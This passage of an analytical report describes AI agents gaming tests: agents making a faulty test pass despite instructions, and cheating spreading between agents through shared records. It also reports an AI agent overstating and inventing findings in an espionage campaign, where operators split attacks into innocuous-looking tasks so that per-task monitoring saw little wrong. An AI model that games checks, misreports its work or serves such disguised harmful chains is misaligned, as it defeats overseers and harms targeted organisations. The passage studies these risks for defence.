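In a 2025 espionage campaign, the people in charge hid its purpose from the AI agents they used. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

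Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked on a series of tasks for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving them.

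The group's scaffold divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude carried out these tasks but could not see their wider purpose, and the operators misled it about why they wanted the work done. The scaffold tracked each attack's progress, combined results from many sessions and chose what to request next. Claude also wrote detailed notes, which let the operators resume after an interruption or hand the work to another team.

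Of the incidents described here, this case comes closest to the last step of the inference, in which a chain carries out a harmful plan that is not in any single call's context. Workers without the harmful context did most of the work in real intrusions. But Anthropic also describes Claude as dividing attacks into tasks for other copies of itself, so some calls had much more information about an operation than others, even if that information misstated its purpose.

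The 80% to 90% figure also measures effort, not foresight. A person who picks the target and decides at each stage whether to continue may spend only a few minutes and still supply most of the plan. The campaign shows that a few human decisions can direct a large amount of execution and of planning for individual attacks, but not that the chain could have worked without those decisions.

Claude's errors were another reason people had to stay involved. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This obstacle may be smaller for newer models. Some of these errors are also easy to catch, since operators can test a login by trying it, but a wrong judgment about which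 documents matter could go unnoticed.

Anthropic detected the campaign because it went on for so long. That fits the way the group had divided the work, since a monitor looking at one task at a time would have seen little that was clearly wrong. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the company could see only what the group did with Claude. Its first account also said that the agents had made thousands of requests per second, which it had to correct to often several per second.

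### Cheating that passes between agents

The agent that pointed out that its peers were attacking Hugging Face may have been influenced by them, or may only have been looking for an excuse. Experiments can distinguish these possibilities better than an investigation can. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each one.

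The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments.

| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, in the same conversation | 70% |
| An empty record on an earlier problem, in the same conversation | 32% |
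| Notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat on an earlier problem | 39% |
| Notes from an agent that had seen an empty record on an earlier problem | 32% |

Even with nothing to copy, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. An accepted cheat then seems to have given other agents a method that worked and suggested to them that the rule did not really apply. When the record included an extra line showing that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, even though the method was still available.

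Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the previous submissions of six neighbours, without any labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. That comparison is weaker evidence than the team experiments, because Vaid planted only the first cheater and did not choose which agents would later have cheating neighbours. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

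Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. In the networks, they held cheating to 12% instead of 30%. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record showed a cheat without a label, but 82% did if the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat.

These results are a problem for Meyerson and colleagues' argument that having several calls work on each step makes collusion harder. Suppose a scaffold counts all cheats as one answer and all honest work as another, and accepts whichever answer first leads by three votes. If 7% of calls cheat, as they did when working alone, cheating wins about once in 2,300 rounds of voting. If the calls can see an accepted cheat and 94% of them copy it, cheating wins almost every time. Voting protects a chain from misconduct only while the voters cannot see each other's work, so a chain that shares notes loses some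 of that protection.

The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

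The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to a chain that starts each call afresh. An agent that kept its own history was much more likely to cheat again. A fresh agent that received only written notes was barely affected, and the difference of seven percentage points could easily be chance. Starting with a new context therefore seems to remove most of the habit, much as deleting earlier turns helped the models that were adding up numbers, but anything useful in the notes remains. Vaid's fresh agents couldn't use the old cheat because they faced a different problem, whereas newcomers to OpenAI's message board found methods and assignments for the same test they were taking.
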